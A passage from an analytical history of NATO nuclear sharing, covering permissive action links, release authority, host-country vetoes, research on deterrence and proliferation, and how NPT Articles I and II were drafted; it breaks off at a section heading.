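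Wiesner offered Kennedy five programmes for locking nuclear weapons in Europe. The smallest covered the Jupiters and four aircraft in each allied squadron that normally stood alert, and cost $2.9 million. The largest covered every American and allied weapon committed to NATO in Europe, including those in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters, and would cost about $23 million, with completion in August 1964. Kennedy chose the largest. Cost evidently did not deter him. Locking only the allies' bombs would not have stopped an American crew that acted without orders, and it would have been awkward to explain to the allies.

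### What the lock blocks, and who holds the code

A permissive action link (PAL) interrupts the arming of a weapon. For most bombs and longer-range missiles, Wiesner recommended an electromechanical lock that had to receive a preset number before the weapon would work. Some bombs could not easily take this lock, so as a stopgap technicians would fit a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. The plugs would be kept in safes that could destroy their contents.

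The lock does not affect the aircraft, so a pilot could still take off with a locked bomb, fly to the target and drop it, but the bomb should not produce a nuclear explosion. The alert aircraft had lacked this protection. The American custodian no longer had to stop the pilot, as long as the custodian did not have the code or did not give it up.

Wiesner left open the separate question of who should hold the code, which could be any level of command. If a distant headquarters held it, nobody at the base could arm the bomb on their own, but the bomb would be useless if the message failed to arrive. If the custodian at the base held it, the weapon would be as ready as it had been before the lock, and control would again depend on one person. Commanders could also keep the code at headquarters at first and send it to the custodian as a crisis worsened. Giving each weapon its own code would limit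 the damage from a leak but require a more complicated set of messages.

Wiesner answered the worry about communications by arguing that the code could travel wherever the order to attack could. A headquarters that cannot send that order has no real control anyway. This argument is persuasive for a deliberate release in peacetime conditions, but less so for a war in which an attack has already destroyed the headquarters or the links to the base. That case most worried officers who wanted the weapons ready to use.

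The current rules for holding and sending the codes are secret. Kristensen and colleagues mention only that the storage vaults at bases such as Kleine Brogel in Belgium come with the command and communications software needed to unlock the weapons.

### Wrong guesses and other limits

Kristensen and colleagues also relay a claim by Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, that people could easily bypass PALs until 1977 because the code was widely known to be eight zeros. Blair had been a launch officer for Minuteman missiles in the United States, so his account is better evidence about those missiles than about bombs in Europe. But the same problem could arise with any coded lock, because officers who care most about being able to fire have a reason to make the code easy, and a code that everyone knows only delays use of the weapon.

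The most modern PALs have codes of 6 or 12 digits and a mechanism that disables the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The limit on attempts matters because a six-digit code has only a million possible values, so someone who could try one every second would find it within 12 days. If the weapon stopped working after a hypothetical ten wrong guesses, the chance of finding the code in time would be one in 100,000 with six digits and one in 100 billion with 12.

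Even a perfect lock leaves several dangers. Thieves could still steal the weapon, and its nuclear material would be valuable to them. A capable state that held the weapon for long enough might bypass the lock or rebuild the device, which is why Wiesner wanted research on self-destruction. Someone could also force or persuade a person who has the code to reveal it. After a proper release, the lock gives no further protection, so it cannot stop a pilot from bombing the wrong target.

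A PAL also doesn't reassure an ally that fears abandonment. It makes the leader's refusal more effective, because the ally can no longer hope to use the weapon in desperation if the president hesitates. The leader may even want its rivals to have similar locks, since an unauthorised launch by a rival would endanger it too. *The Other Missiles of October* (Nash, 1997) includes a deliberate leak to the Soviets of information about PALs among the Kennedy administration's quiet efforts to cooperate with Moscow.

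### From a request to take-off today

Suppose NATO was at war and an ally wanted a Belgian aircraft to carry out a nuclear strike from Kleine Brogel. The published outline starts with consultation. Under procedures that followed the Athens Guidelines of 1962, a request or proposal to use nuclear weapons would go to NATO's council or its defence committee, where every country could give its view. "Special weight" would be given to the views of the countries most directly affected, which are those that would supply the warhead or the aircraft, or from whose territory the attack would come.

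An ally whose views carry special weight still has no veto, and the guidelines promised consultation only "if time permitted". In 1962 the allies accepted that the opportunity to consult might be extremely limited. In 1989 the Australian nuclear expert Des Ball, quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, found it hard to imagine a decision-making system less able to work in time than NATO's.

On paper, the next step is political approval. The 2022 factsheet requires approval by the Nuclear Planning Group. Because NATO bodies decide by consensus, this requirement, read literally, would let any member of the group block a mission. But since the early Cold War, the United States has maintained that no president would accept an allied veto over the use of American weapons. The two positions are compatible if approval is required only for NATO missions, since the president could then order American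 forces to attack outside NATO's procedure.

*Towards a French nuclear umbrella* (Bardio, 2025) describes the US president as having sole authority over the bombs' use. The host government would also have to order its own air force to take part. At a Belgian base, the American squadron would then hand the bomb over to the Belgian air force, people with the code would unlock it, and crews would load it, though the exact order of these steps is not public. A Belgian pilot would then fly it to the target.

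| Step | Who acts | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Request and consultation | Allied governments, through NATO | Policy, and only if there is time |
| Political approval | Nuclear Planning Group | Policy |
| Authorisation to use the weapon | US president | Law, through the president's constitutional role as commander in chief; the detailed procedures are policy and largely classified |
| Order to the host's air force | Host government | The host's own law on who commands its forces; its agreements with the United States are classified |
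| Unlocking | Whoever the United States gives the code | American policy; codes and procedures are classified |
| Handover and loading | American squadron and host crews | American law requires US custody until release; the handover procedure is classified |
| Flight and attack | Host pilot | Military orders; targets and recall procedures are classified |

The steps in the first two rows are most of what an ally can cite publicly, and they are also the easiest for a government to skip. No American statute requires the president to wait for the Nuclear Planning Group. The later steps are harder to skip because each needs a particular object or person: a code, a bomb, an aircraft and a pilot.

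### Who can say no

If the leader and the host each answer yes or no, there are four possible results.

| Leader | Host | Can the host's aircraft use the bomb? | Can the leader's other forces act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No, the aircraft and crew stay on the ground | Yes |
| No | Yes | No, the bomb stays locked and in American custody | No, the president has not authorised it |
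| No | No | No | No |

The leader and the host are equals in the column for the host's aircraft, since either can prevent an attack. The last column depends entirely on the leader. If the host refuses, the United States can still use submarines, long-range bombers or aircraft based in another country. But the host has no other nuclear weapons to use if the leader refuses, unless it has its own arsenal, as Britain does.

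Britain's veto over the Thor missiles gave it little influence over the wider crisis in October 1962. It could have kept every Thor on the ground by refusing to turn a key, but the United States had an estimated 5,000 other warheads able to strike the Soviet Union, and the decisions that might start a war concerned Cuba. Kennedy promised to telephone Macmillan before doing anything drastic. Sir Harold Caccia, the senior official at the Foreign Office, advised that this "does not mean that we shall be consulted". He thought asking for more time would only convince Kennedy that Britain wanted to "chicken out".

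People still call the present arrangement "dual key". The label is defensible for the host's aircraft, because both governments have to act before those aircraft can carry out a nuclear attack. But Bardio warns that the label can mislead, since the host can only withhold its participation and cannot use the weapon independently. The host's "key" is its aircraft, its crew and its consent, and the bomb has no second lock with a Belgian or German code.

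Host governments have a weaker position than Britain had with Thor. Only one machine could launch the Thor warhead from its pad, and the British key was part of it. A B61-12 bomb also fits American F-15E, F-16 and F-35A fighters, so a host that withholds its own aircraft removes only one of several ways to deliver the bomb. At Aviano in Italy, the bombs are for American aircraft. A host government can also refuse to let American aircraft fly a nuclear mission from its territory. The United States would then have to defy the host or move the bombs to another country before using them, but the refusal would apply only to missions flown from the host's territory.

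## What allies gained and what was withheld

A host country can ground its own aircraft, but it cannot make the United States use a bomb. Host governments accepted those terms because hosting brought other benefits, though none gave them control of the weapons.

| What a host gets | What the United States withholds |
|---|---|
| Presence: American weapons and personnel on its territory | Ownership, and any promise that the weapons will stay |
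| Training and exercises for its pilots and ground crews | The codes that unlock the bombs |
| Classified information on delivering the weapons and on their effects | Knowledge of how to design and build one |
| A voice in planning, through the Nuclear Planning Group | A right to demand that the president use a weapon |
| A veto over its own aircraft | A veto over American attacks from elsewhere |

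The American troops on allied soil matter as well as the bombs. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes these thousands of troops as "skin in the game", because a large Soviet attack would have involved them from the start. Britain is an exception to the withholding of design information, since a separate 1958 agreement gave it such information from the United States for its own warheads.

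Taking part also drew qualified people away from conventional forces, which the Kennedy administration wanted the allies to build up. In July 1961 the American embassy in Paris reported that host countries felt compelled to assign their "most qualified personnel" to nuclear-capable weapons, according to Sayle's *A nuclear education*, a history of how the United States came to tell its allies more.

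### From secrecy to the Athens guidelines

In the 1950s NATO's war plans relied on nuclear weapons that most of its members knew very little about. Field Marshal Montgomery, the British deputy to NATO's supreme commander, complained of too much "United States Eyes Only" at headquarters. In 1953 the Americans also pressed the secretary general, Lord Ismay, not to raise certain atomic questions in NATO's council, where every member has a seat. The British had wanted to avoid such a discussion a year earlier because they feared a public split.

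Even senior officials disagreed about who could order a nuclear attack. In June 1960 General Adolf Heusinger, West Germany's top officer, said that NATO's supreme commander needed the unanimous approval of the NATO council. His own defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, thought the American president's authority would be enough, and admitted that the question had "deliberately been left somewhat vague". General Lauris Norstad, then supreme commander, later told an interviewer that in a war he would have spoken separately to the countries concerned instead of going to the council.

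The vagueness let each ally believe that it had a say, as long as nobody asked for a written rule. In 1961 Dirk Stikker, who became secretary general that year, tried to write one. Under his formula, using nuclear weapons would have required the votes of West Germany, France and either the United States or Britain. Sayle calls the idea "deeply unpopular", which is not surprising, since other allies could have outvoted the United States on the use of its own weapons, and the votes of most smaller allies would not have been essential.

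At Athens in May 1962 the allies settled for consultation without votes. The guidelines covered three situations:

- After an unmistakable Soviet nuclear attack, NATO would reply with nuclear weapons, and there might be almost no time to consult.
- After a full-scale conventional attack, NATO would use nuclear weapons if necessary, and would probably have time to consult first.
- After a smaller conventional attack that NATO's forces could not hold, the allies would consult before any nuclear use.

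An ally therefore had the most say in the least extreme case, a limited attack. This still had some value for a front-line country, because a limited attack that escalated was one of the more likely ways for a nuclear war to start on its territory.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, also used the Athens meeting to give the allies a long classified account of American nuclear strategy. American officials had gradually concluded that some of NATO's worst tensions arose because the allies didn't know how many weapons the United States had or what it meant to do with them. McNamara decided that a "nuclear education" would serve American interests best. This diagnosis suited the United States, since information was much easier to share than authority. But it was incomplete, because an ally could understand the American plan perfectly and still doubt that a president would carry it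 out.

### The Multilateral Force

Other American officials thought the allies needed weapons that were at least partly their own. Norstad wanted a NATO force of land-based medium-range missiles. He claimed that French officials had urged him to create one so that France could "cease production of their own nuclear weapons", though his interest in the project is a reason for some caution about that claim.

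In December 1960 the Eisenhower administration proposed a sea-based version of the idea, a Multilateral Force that would begin with submarines. By 1963 the plan was for 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles. The participating countries would share ownership and costs. Each ship's crew would come from at least three countries, so that no government could simply order its sailors to take a ship home.

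Mixed crews addressed the danger of seizure. A trial on an American destroyer in 1964 and 1965 showed that such crews could run a ship, but it did not settle who could fire the missiles. The United States intended to keep a veto, so the force would have given West Germany only "a limited say", in the words of *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024), a study of German nuclear politics.

The American veto made it very hard to win support for the force. Allies would pay for an expensive fleet that could not fire without the president, who already had plenty of missiles that they did not have to pay for. But if the United States gave up the veto, West Germany might help to start a nuclear attack against American wishes, less than 20 years after the Second World War. Few other governments would accept that, and many members of Congress would not either. Some American supporters hinted that the United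 States might give up its veto if Europe one day united politically. That alarmed opponents, but the prospect was too distant to win over many allies.

West Germany was the only major ally that strongly wanted the Multilateral Force. France stayed out, Britain proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force instead, and the Soviet Union objected in the talks on a non-proliferation treaty. In December 1964 President Johnson told his officials to stop pressing the allies to join, and without American pressure the project soon failed.

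### The Nuclear Planning Group

In 1965 McNamara proposed instead that a small number of defence ministers meet to discuss nuclear policy, and in December 1966 NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group on that model. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy permanently held four of its original seven seats, and other allies took turns in the other three.

The Nuclear Planning Group avoided the argument that had sunk the Multilateral Force because it didn't change who owned the weapons or who made the final decision to use them. It needed no fleet, no joint budget for missiles and no change in American law. It also gave allies that wanted more than a briefing a part in writing policy. British and West German officials drafted the paper behind NATO's 1969 guidelines on the first use of short-range nuclear weapons, so the countries where the alliance would probably fight wrote much of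 the text on how a nuclear war might begin.

The group also influenced decisions about weapons. In 1977 it created a High Level Group of senior officials from national capitals, whose work led to NATO's 1979 decision to put 572 new American missiles in Western Europe. A planning body can therefore give allies real influence, years before a crisis, over what an alliance's leading country builds and where it goes. Allies have much less influence during a crisis, because the US president has never promised to follow the group's advice.

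West Germany had wanted a share in a nuclear force, but by 1966 the best it was offered was a role in consultations through NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. The group's long life therefore doesn't prove that it satisfied every member.

### How the Jupiters left Turkey

The Cuban missile crisis showed how little say a host had over whether the weapons stayed. On 27 October 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in exchange for the Soviet Union removing its missiles from Cuba. That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would be gone within four or five months, as long as the Soviet Union kept quiet about it. Only a handful of the president's advisers knew about the deal, and nobody consulted the Turkish government.

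The Americans had doubted the value of the Jupiter missiles for some time and had come to see them as a liability. The missiles stood above ground, where a surprise attack could easily destroy them, and submarines could soon do the same job more safely. But Turkey valued them as a sign of American commitment, and it objected when Kennedy's officials considered cancelling the deployment in 1961, partly because its parliament had just approved the money.

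In January 1963 the United States asked Turkey and Italy to agree to the removal of the Jupiter missiles they hosted, presenting it as modernisation, and both governments agreed. Submarines with Polaris missiles would patrol the Mediterranean instead, and one visited the Turkish port of Izmir that April. American officials continued to deny that the removal was part of a trade with the Soviet Union. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, who had edited Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir of the Cuban missile crisis, admitted that he had cut its explicit account of the trade.

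The United States needed Turkey's consent to launch the Jupiter missiles based there. It also asked for Turkey's consent to remove them, but only after the president had promised Moscow that he would. Khrushchev likewise agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba without consulting Fidel Castro, who heard the news from the media.

The trade can fairly be defended. A war over Cuba could well have brought a Soviet attack on Turkey, so Turkey had as much reason as anyone to want the crisis over. Turkey also stayed in the alliance and kept the American aircraft bombs on its soil, and it may have lost very little militarily. But a host that took the missiles as proof of a lasting American commitment was mistaken, since the United States could bargain them away in an evening.

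### Did stationed weapons deter attack?

Most of the benefit of hosting is supposed to come from deterrence. Putting weapons on an ally's territory is expensive and visible, so it should persuade an enemy that the leader is serious about defending that ally. Political scientists call this a sunk-cost signal because the leader spends the money up front. A public treaty is a hand-tying signal, which requires little upfront spending but would damage the leader's reputation with the other allies it has promised to defend if it broke the treaty.

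Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, tested whether hosting another country's nuclear weapons and having a nuclear-armed ally each deter attack. They searched declassified documents and other historical sources for every publicly known foreign deployment of nuclear weapons up to 2000 and found 23, by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The difference in how often hosts and non-hosts were attacked was "statistically negligible", according to their summary, *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*. But having a nuclear-armed ally was associated with a clearly lower risk of attack, and the risk was also lower than with an ally that had no nuclear weapons.

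A negligible difference does not prove that the deployments had no effect. Attacks on countries are rare and there were only 23 deployments, so a modest benefit could easily go undetected.

Selection bias is also a problem because leaders do not choose hosts at random. Suppose threatened countries face a 4 per cent chance of attack each year and safer ones face 2 per cent. If the leader sends bombs only to the threatened countries, and the bombs halve the danger, both groups end up at 2 per cent. A simple comparison would then find no effect, even though the bombs had prevented half of the attacks on their hosts. Controlling for how threatened each country was would help, but only as far as researchers could measure the threat as governments saw it at the time.

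How serious this problem is depends on why the weapons were placed in particular countries. *Nuclear Strategy, Nonproliferation, and the Causes of Foreign Nuclear Deployments* (2014) identifies two main reasons, protecting allies and projecting military power. If protection was a main reason, hosts were probably in more danger than other countries, and the comparison would understate the weapons' effect. In a doctoral dissertation on American deployments, Sorg found support for power projection and for reassuring allies, but not for extended deterrence. If Sorg is right, the weapons went to allies the United States wanted to reassure, which were not necessarily those in most danger, and the bias would be smaller.

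The finding about alliances also has a selection problem. A nuclear power might avoid promising to defend a country it expects to be attacked, which would make its promises look more protective than they are. Even so, given the results, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that bombs in Belgium deter an attack that the North Atlantic Treaty and American submarines would not. Fuhrmann and Sechser conclude that the case for keeping the bombs in Europe is "particularly weak".

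### Did they restrain allied weapons programmes?

Nuclear weapons stationed in an allied country might persuade it not to build its own, even if they fail to deter an enemy. The evidence for this effect is better than the evidence for deterrence, though the studies disagree about which kind of commitment caused it.

Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) compares alliances, stationed nuclear weapons and stationed troops. A threatened state may want its own bomb because it fears abandonment by its protector. It may also refuse to host the protector's weapons because it fears entrapment, which means being dragged by those weapons into a war it would rather avoid. Reiter's statistical tests found strong evidence that stationed weapons reduced the motive to build a bomb, very limited evidence that alliances did, and no evidence that troops did.

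*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) is more positive about security guarantees, concluding that they significantly reduce a state's inclination to seek nuclear weapons. It combines a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. The disagreement may be partly because these commitments tend to come together. West Germany had a treaty, hundreds of thousands of American troops and American bombs, so it is hard to separate their effects statistically.

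Reiter's result has a selection problem of its own. Sayle records that NATO planned nuclear stockpiles in Norway, Denmark and France that were never established. Norway and Denmark did not want nuclear weapons on their soil in peacetime, which fits the fear of entrapment. France was building its own bomb. If the states most determined to have a bomb tend to refuse to host another country's, the remaining hosts will look unusually restrained even if hosting does nothing to discourage them from seeking their own.

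Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, uses a detailed history of West Germany from 1954 to 1969 to argue that reassurance was never enough to keep an ally from seeking nuclear weapons. An ally in a dangerous place cannot be sure that its protector will still be there in 20 years, so it has reason to want both the protection and a bomb. On this account, the protector has to threaten to leave if the ally builds a bomb and promise to stay if it does not. The threat works only on an ally that depends heavily on the protector's forces, as West Germany did.

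Hosting American nuclear weapons did not always stop an ally from wanting its own. Miller (2016), reviewing Gerzhoy's article in *Article Review 50*, calls the American commitment to West Germany perhaps the strongest the United States has ever given an ally. West German troops had physical access to American weapons, but their government was still interested in having its own. By Gerzhoy's count, 12 of 27 states under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons, and South Korea and Taiwan did so while hosting American ones.

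That count shows that protection often failed to remove the temptation. Protection may still have had an effect, since the count doesn't measure how many of the 27 would have tried without it. The count also gives equal weight to states that explored the idea and states that pursued it seriously.

Miller finds Gerzhoy's history convincing but thinks it leaves unclear what it takes to reassure an ally. Gerzhoy stresses troops and consultation on strategy, but West Germany began to consider nuclear weapons again when Johnson dropped the Multilateral Force, which suggests that the promise of a share in control had helped reassure it. Miller also asks why allies did not expect American threats and avoid weapons programmes from the start. He suggests that the United States had no firm reputation for enforcing non-proliferation until the 1970s.

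| Study | Evidence | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann and Sechser | Statistical comparison using 23 deployments, up to 2000 | Nuclear-armed allies deter attack; stationing adds nothing detectable | Leaders may send weapons to countries already in danger |
| Reiter | Statistical tests and case studies | Stationed weapons reduce the motive to build a bomb; alliances barely do | States set on a bomb may refuse to host |
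| Bleek and Lorber | Statistical tests and South Korea | Security guarantees reduce the inclination to seek a bomb | Treaties, troops and weapons often come together |
| Gerzhoy | Archival history of West Germany, 1954–1969 | Restraint required threats as well as promises | One country, unusually dependent on its protector |

These findings are compatible. An enemy deciding whether to attack mostly needs to know whether the United States would fight, and the treaty already addresses that. An ally deciding whether to build a bomb also cares how the United States treats it, and hosting a stockpile and having a seat in the planning meetings give it some evidence of that. West Germany's history suggests that such evidence helped dissuade it from building a bomb but would not have been enough without American pressure.

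### The dispute over the bombs' value

Supporters of nuclear sharing can point out that the countries most exposed to Russia want more of it. Poland has repeatedly asked to take part, and South Korean leaders have asked the United States to explore something similar, according to the Bulletin. People in several host countries used to want the bombs removed because having them made the bases a target, but that opposition largely faded after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

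Critics reply that the bombs are mostly symbolic, because an aircraft would have to get through Russia's air defences to drop one and the United States has missiles that avoid the problem. Stealthy F-35s weaken this criticism but don't remove it. Many supporters would also accept that the bombs are partly symbolic and say they are meant to be, since reassurance depends on what allies believe. The bombs are therefore worth less when other American actions undermine that belief.

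The more serious objection is that hosting the bombs is dangerous. China Military Online's *NATO may accelerate forward deployment of nuclear forces* (2026) claims that wider sharing would raise the risk of nuclear conflict. The source is the military of a rival that wants fewer American weapons near it, but the worry is reasonable. Walberque, a strong supporter of sharing, calculates in *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear sharing* (2026) that Russia could destroy all the American bombs in Europe, and all the aircraft meant to carry them, by hitting seven air bases. In a crisis, that would give Russia a reason to strike early and NATO a reason to use the bombs before losing them.

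The Bulletin argues that nuclear sharing makes the weapons less likely to be used, because both the American president and European leaders have to agree. This requirement guards against a hasty decision by NATO, but it doesn't reduce Russia's temptation to strike first.

Walberque proposes spreading the aircraft across hundreds of airfields, and even motorways, early in a crisis. That would make a disarming strike much harder, but it would also move bombs from their vaults to places with fewer guards. A Russian officer watching them disperse might take it for preparation to attack.

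### New hosts and other protectors

Doubts about American protection have grown quickly since 2025. *The U.S. Military Needs to Relearn Nuclear Signaling*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, warned in May 2025 that American extended deterrence was losing credibility as the Trump administration openly re-examined its alliances. The 2026 National Defense Strategy kept the nuclear promise to Europe but said the allies must take responsibility for their conventional defence. The Bulletin adds that the administration threatened to annex Greenland, part of NATO member Denmark, went to war with Iran without notifying its allies, and threatened to leave NATO when they did not send ships to help.

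Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, argues that a threat to fight a nuclear war for another country is hard to believe unless that country's fate is vital to one's own. It says the main allies could now defend themselves, including with nuclear weapons, so the United States should leave unnecessary commitments. The argument about credibility is old and serious, but leaving those commitments would probably lead to more nuclear-armed states, which American governments have spent 60 years trying to prevent.

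The talks reported in June 2026 could instead lead to more sharing. ABC News' *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence* (2026) reported that both governments acknowledged discussing their part in NATO's nuclear deterrent. In July, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, did not rule out more American nuclear weapons in Europe, according to inSüdthüringen's *Abschreckung gegen Russland*, a German newspaper report.

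Poland could take a bigger role without hosting bombs. Walberque thinks new permanent storage is highly unlikely, partly because a new host would need both an agreement for cooperation and a stockpile agreement. He expects NATO to certify more allies' F-35As to carry the bombs instead, which he reads the law as allowing without either agreement. The present and planned sharing countries have or have ordered 213 of these aircraft. He calculates that the other allies' F-35As would bring the total to between 600 and 650, but he counts Belgium twice, and the correct total is about 570 to 615. That is several times the number of American bombs in Europe, so most of these aircraft would have no nuclear bombs to carry unless the United States sent more. The extra aircraft would mainly be replacements in case the first ones were lost.

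An ally with certified aircraft but no bombs would get the training, the exercises and a veto over its own pilots. It would not get the American presence that comes with a stockpile, and Reiter's results suggest that this presence is what restrains allies.

Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, sees the Nuclear Planning Group as half of a bargain in which most European states gave up the idea of their own bombs and got more say in American strategy, according to *Сделката за ядрените оръжия, която може да спаси НАТО*, a Bulgarian summary of his essay in Foreign Affairs. He doubts that more weapons would help, because they cannot convince Europeans that the United States would keep its word during a political quarrel with them. Politicians in Poland, Sweden and Germany have begun to discuss national arsenals, but he thinks these would take years to build and would strain the non-proliferation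 system. He favours a new agreement with a larger European role.

France offers allies an alternative to American protection, on stricter terms. In May 2025 President Emmanuel Macron said he was ready to discuss basing nuclear-armed French aircraft in other European countries, but that the French president would always decide whether to use the weapons. In March 2026 he announced a policy of "forward deterrence", which includes a larger French arsenal, closer links to conventional precision weapons, and exercises with several allies.

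A country that hosted French aircraft would have French forces on its soil and practice in working with them. French pilots would fly the nuclear missions, so the host could not block them by withholding its own aircraft, as Belgium can today, but it could still refuse to let the French use its bases. France is also outside the Nuclear Planning Group, so the host would need new arrangements with France to have any say in planning. France does have the advantage of being much closer to the danger than the United States, and it cannot easily stand aside from a war in Europe. But Poland would have to ask whether a French president would risk Paris for Warsaw, much as Charles de Gaulle once asked whether an American president would risk New York for Paris.

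*Atomowy szach-mat. Czy samotna Europa ma dość głowic na Rosję?*, an analysis in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that Britain plans to extend additional protection from its Trident submarines to its nine partners in the Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of northern European countries. Britain would not station weapons in those countries under this offer. All nine are in NATO, so British weapons already help to protect them. The offer could still add a promise to each country by name, joint planning in the Nordic and Baltic region, and a guarantee that would hold if NATO could not reach a decision. The partners planned to sign an agreement on a new combat force in November, but it was not yet clear whether the agreement would include a nuclear commitment.

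## How the arrangement was justified under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Greece and Turkey all joined as non-nuclear-weapon states while hosting American weapons that their own forces trained to deliver. The United States had worked out a legal justification for this before anyone signed the treaty, but did not share it with all the signatories.

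### What Articles I and II prohibit

Article I sets out the duties of nuclear-weapon states, and Article II places matching duties on non-nuclear-weapon states. The dispute over nuclear sharing is mostly about five phrases.

| Phrase | What it clearly covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "transfer" | Giving another state a nuclear weapon to keep | Whether moving a weapon to another country is enough, if the owner's troops go with it |
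| "to any recipient whatsoever" | States, alliances and groups of states, apparently even another nuclear power | Whether an American squadron on a Belgian base makes Belgium a recipient |
| "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" | Bombs, warheads and devices for peaceful explosions | Aircraft and missiles, which the articles don't mention |
| "control over such weapons" | Giving away the power to use a weapon without handing over the weapon itself | How much influence amounts to control |
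| "directly, or indirectly" | Routes through a third country or an alliance | Whether a share in planning is an indirect share of control |

Article I also forbids a nuclear-weapon state to "assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear state to make or acquire nuclear weapons, or to acquire control over them. Article II's ban on non-nuclear states seeking or receiving help covers only manufacture. Teaching a Belgian pilot to drop a B61 does not help Belgium manufacture one, but it might help Belgium acquire control of one if the pilot would have control during a war. The case for peacetime training may therefore depend on whether the treaty still applies in wartime.

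### How the wording came about

The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to rule out joint ownership of nuclear weapons, above all by West Germany, while the United States wanted to keep its existing stockpiles, trained allied crews and joint planning. The first public American draft, in August 1965, banned transfers into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state, which would have left room for the Multilateral Force, a proposed jointly owned NATO fleet. The first public Soviet draft, in September, denied non-nuclear states any right "to participate in the ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons, which could have applied to the allied pilots too.

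Spurgeon Keeny, on the staff of the US National Security Council, saw that the Soviets' wording would outlaw NATO's existing arrangements, and that they might drop it if the Americans gave up the Multilateral Force. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017), the fullest defence of NATO's legal position, describes how that trade came about. Alberque worked on arms control at NATO at the time but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

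Many of the other governments in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, which negotiated the treaty in Geneva, wanted something stricter than either draft. India objected to special treatment for members of alliances, saying there "cannot be three categories of nations". In November 1965 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty "void of any loop-holes". The United States voted for that resolution because it considered NATO's arrangements consistent with it.

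In June 1966 Secretary of State Dean Rusk responded to repeated Soviet complaints about West German access to nuclear weapons by drafting a simple ban on giving non-nuclear states "physical access" to them. His colleagues pointed out that the NATO allies already had such access. On 28 June William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had told the Geneva committee that the allies did not transport or aim American nuclear weapons, or attach them to aircraft and missiles. In fact they did all of these things under American control, as the State Department official U. Alexis Johnson told Rusk in *Comments on the Proposed Revision of the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1966). An officer had cleared Foster's statement on the theory that a weapon not yet keyed to fire was "a very expensive chunk of iron filled with uranium". Johnson thought this theory would be very hard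 to defend politically.

Foster's deputy, Adrian Fisher, suggested borrowing from the Atomic Energy Act instead. That law prohibited the transfer of American weapons to another country, but officials had long argued that weapons in American custody had not been transferred. Johnson then proposed a ban on transferring "nuclear weapons or control over them", which is close to the final Article I. He preferred this wording partly because talk of access "invites attention to physical controls". "Transfer", the treaty's main verb, therefore already had a meaning in American law that allowed the existing arrangements, but Swedish or Indian diplomats could not have learned that meaning from the treaty's text.

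American and Soviet negotiators agreed on most of the treaty's wording during a week of talks in New York in September 1966. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, conceded that the treaty should focus on what it prohibited, and that it should cover warheads but not the aircraft and missiles that deliver them. The Soviets dropped language prohibiting participation in nuclear arrangements, access to weapons, training in their use and their "emplacement" on allied territory. The Americans gave up the Multilateral Force. The two governments submitted their joint text to the Geneva committee in August 1967.

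Alberque writes that the Americans tried to remove every ambiguity. Hood (2025), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot*, a legal analysis of nuclear sharing, argues that they wanted the wording to be ambiguous. Fisher's memorandum supports Hood, since Fisher recommended general language that "neither explicitly protects nor rejects" future options. Alberque may still be right that the Americans wanted no ambiguity in their private dealings with Moscow.

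### The questions and answers of April 1967

West Germany wanted to know exactly what the Soviet Union had accepted. In January 1967 its diplomats put 12 questions to Foster in Bonn. American officials reduced these to four, discussed the answers with the NATO allies in early April, and gave them to the Soviet delegation in Geneva on 28 April. Alberque reprints the text:

- **What may states transfer?** The treaty prohibits transfers of bombs, warheads and other nuclear explosives, or control over them. It does not deal with delivery vehicles such as aircraft and missiles.
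- **May NATO members plan and consult?** The treaty does not deal with this, as long as nobody transfers weapons or control as a result.
- **May the United States deploy its weapons on allied territory?** The treaty does not deal with this either, because deployment involves no transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war". At that point the treaty "would no longer be controlling".
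- **Could a united Europe have nuclear weapons?** A new federal state could inherit the weapons of a member such as France, if it controlled its own defence and foreign policy. A looser multilateral body could not receive any.

The first three answers contain the legal case for nuclear sharing. The treaty prohibits only what it names. Stationing a bomb abroad under American guard transfers neither the bomb nor control over it. Handing the bomb to an allied pilot would be a transfer, but it would happen only after a decision to go to war, when the treaty would no longer apply.

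The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out rules for testing such a reading. Interpreters start with the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They also consider later agreements among the parties and later conduct that shows a shared understanding. If the meaning is still unclear, they can turn to the negotiating record, but only for evidence of what all the negotiators understood, not of a private understanding between two of them.

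### What the treaty leaves out

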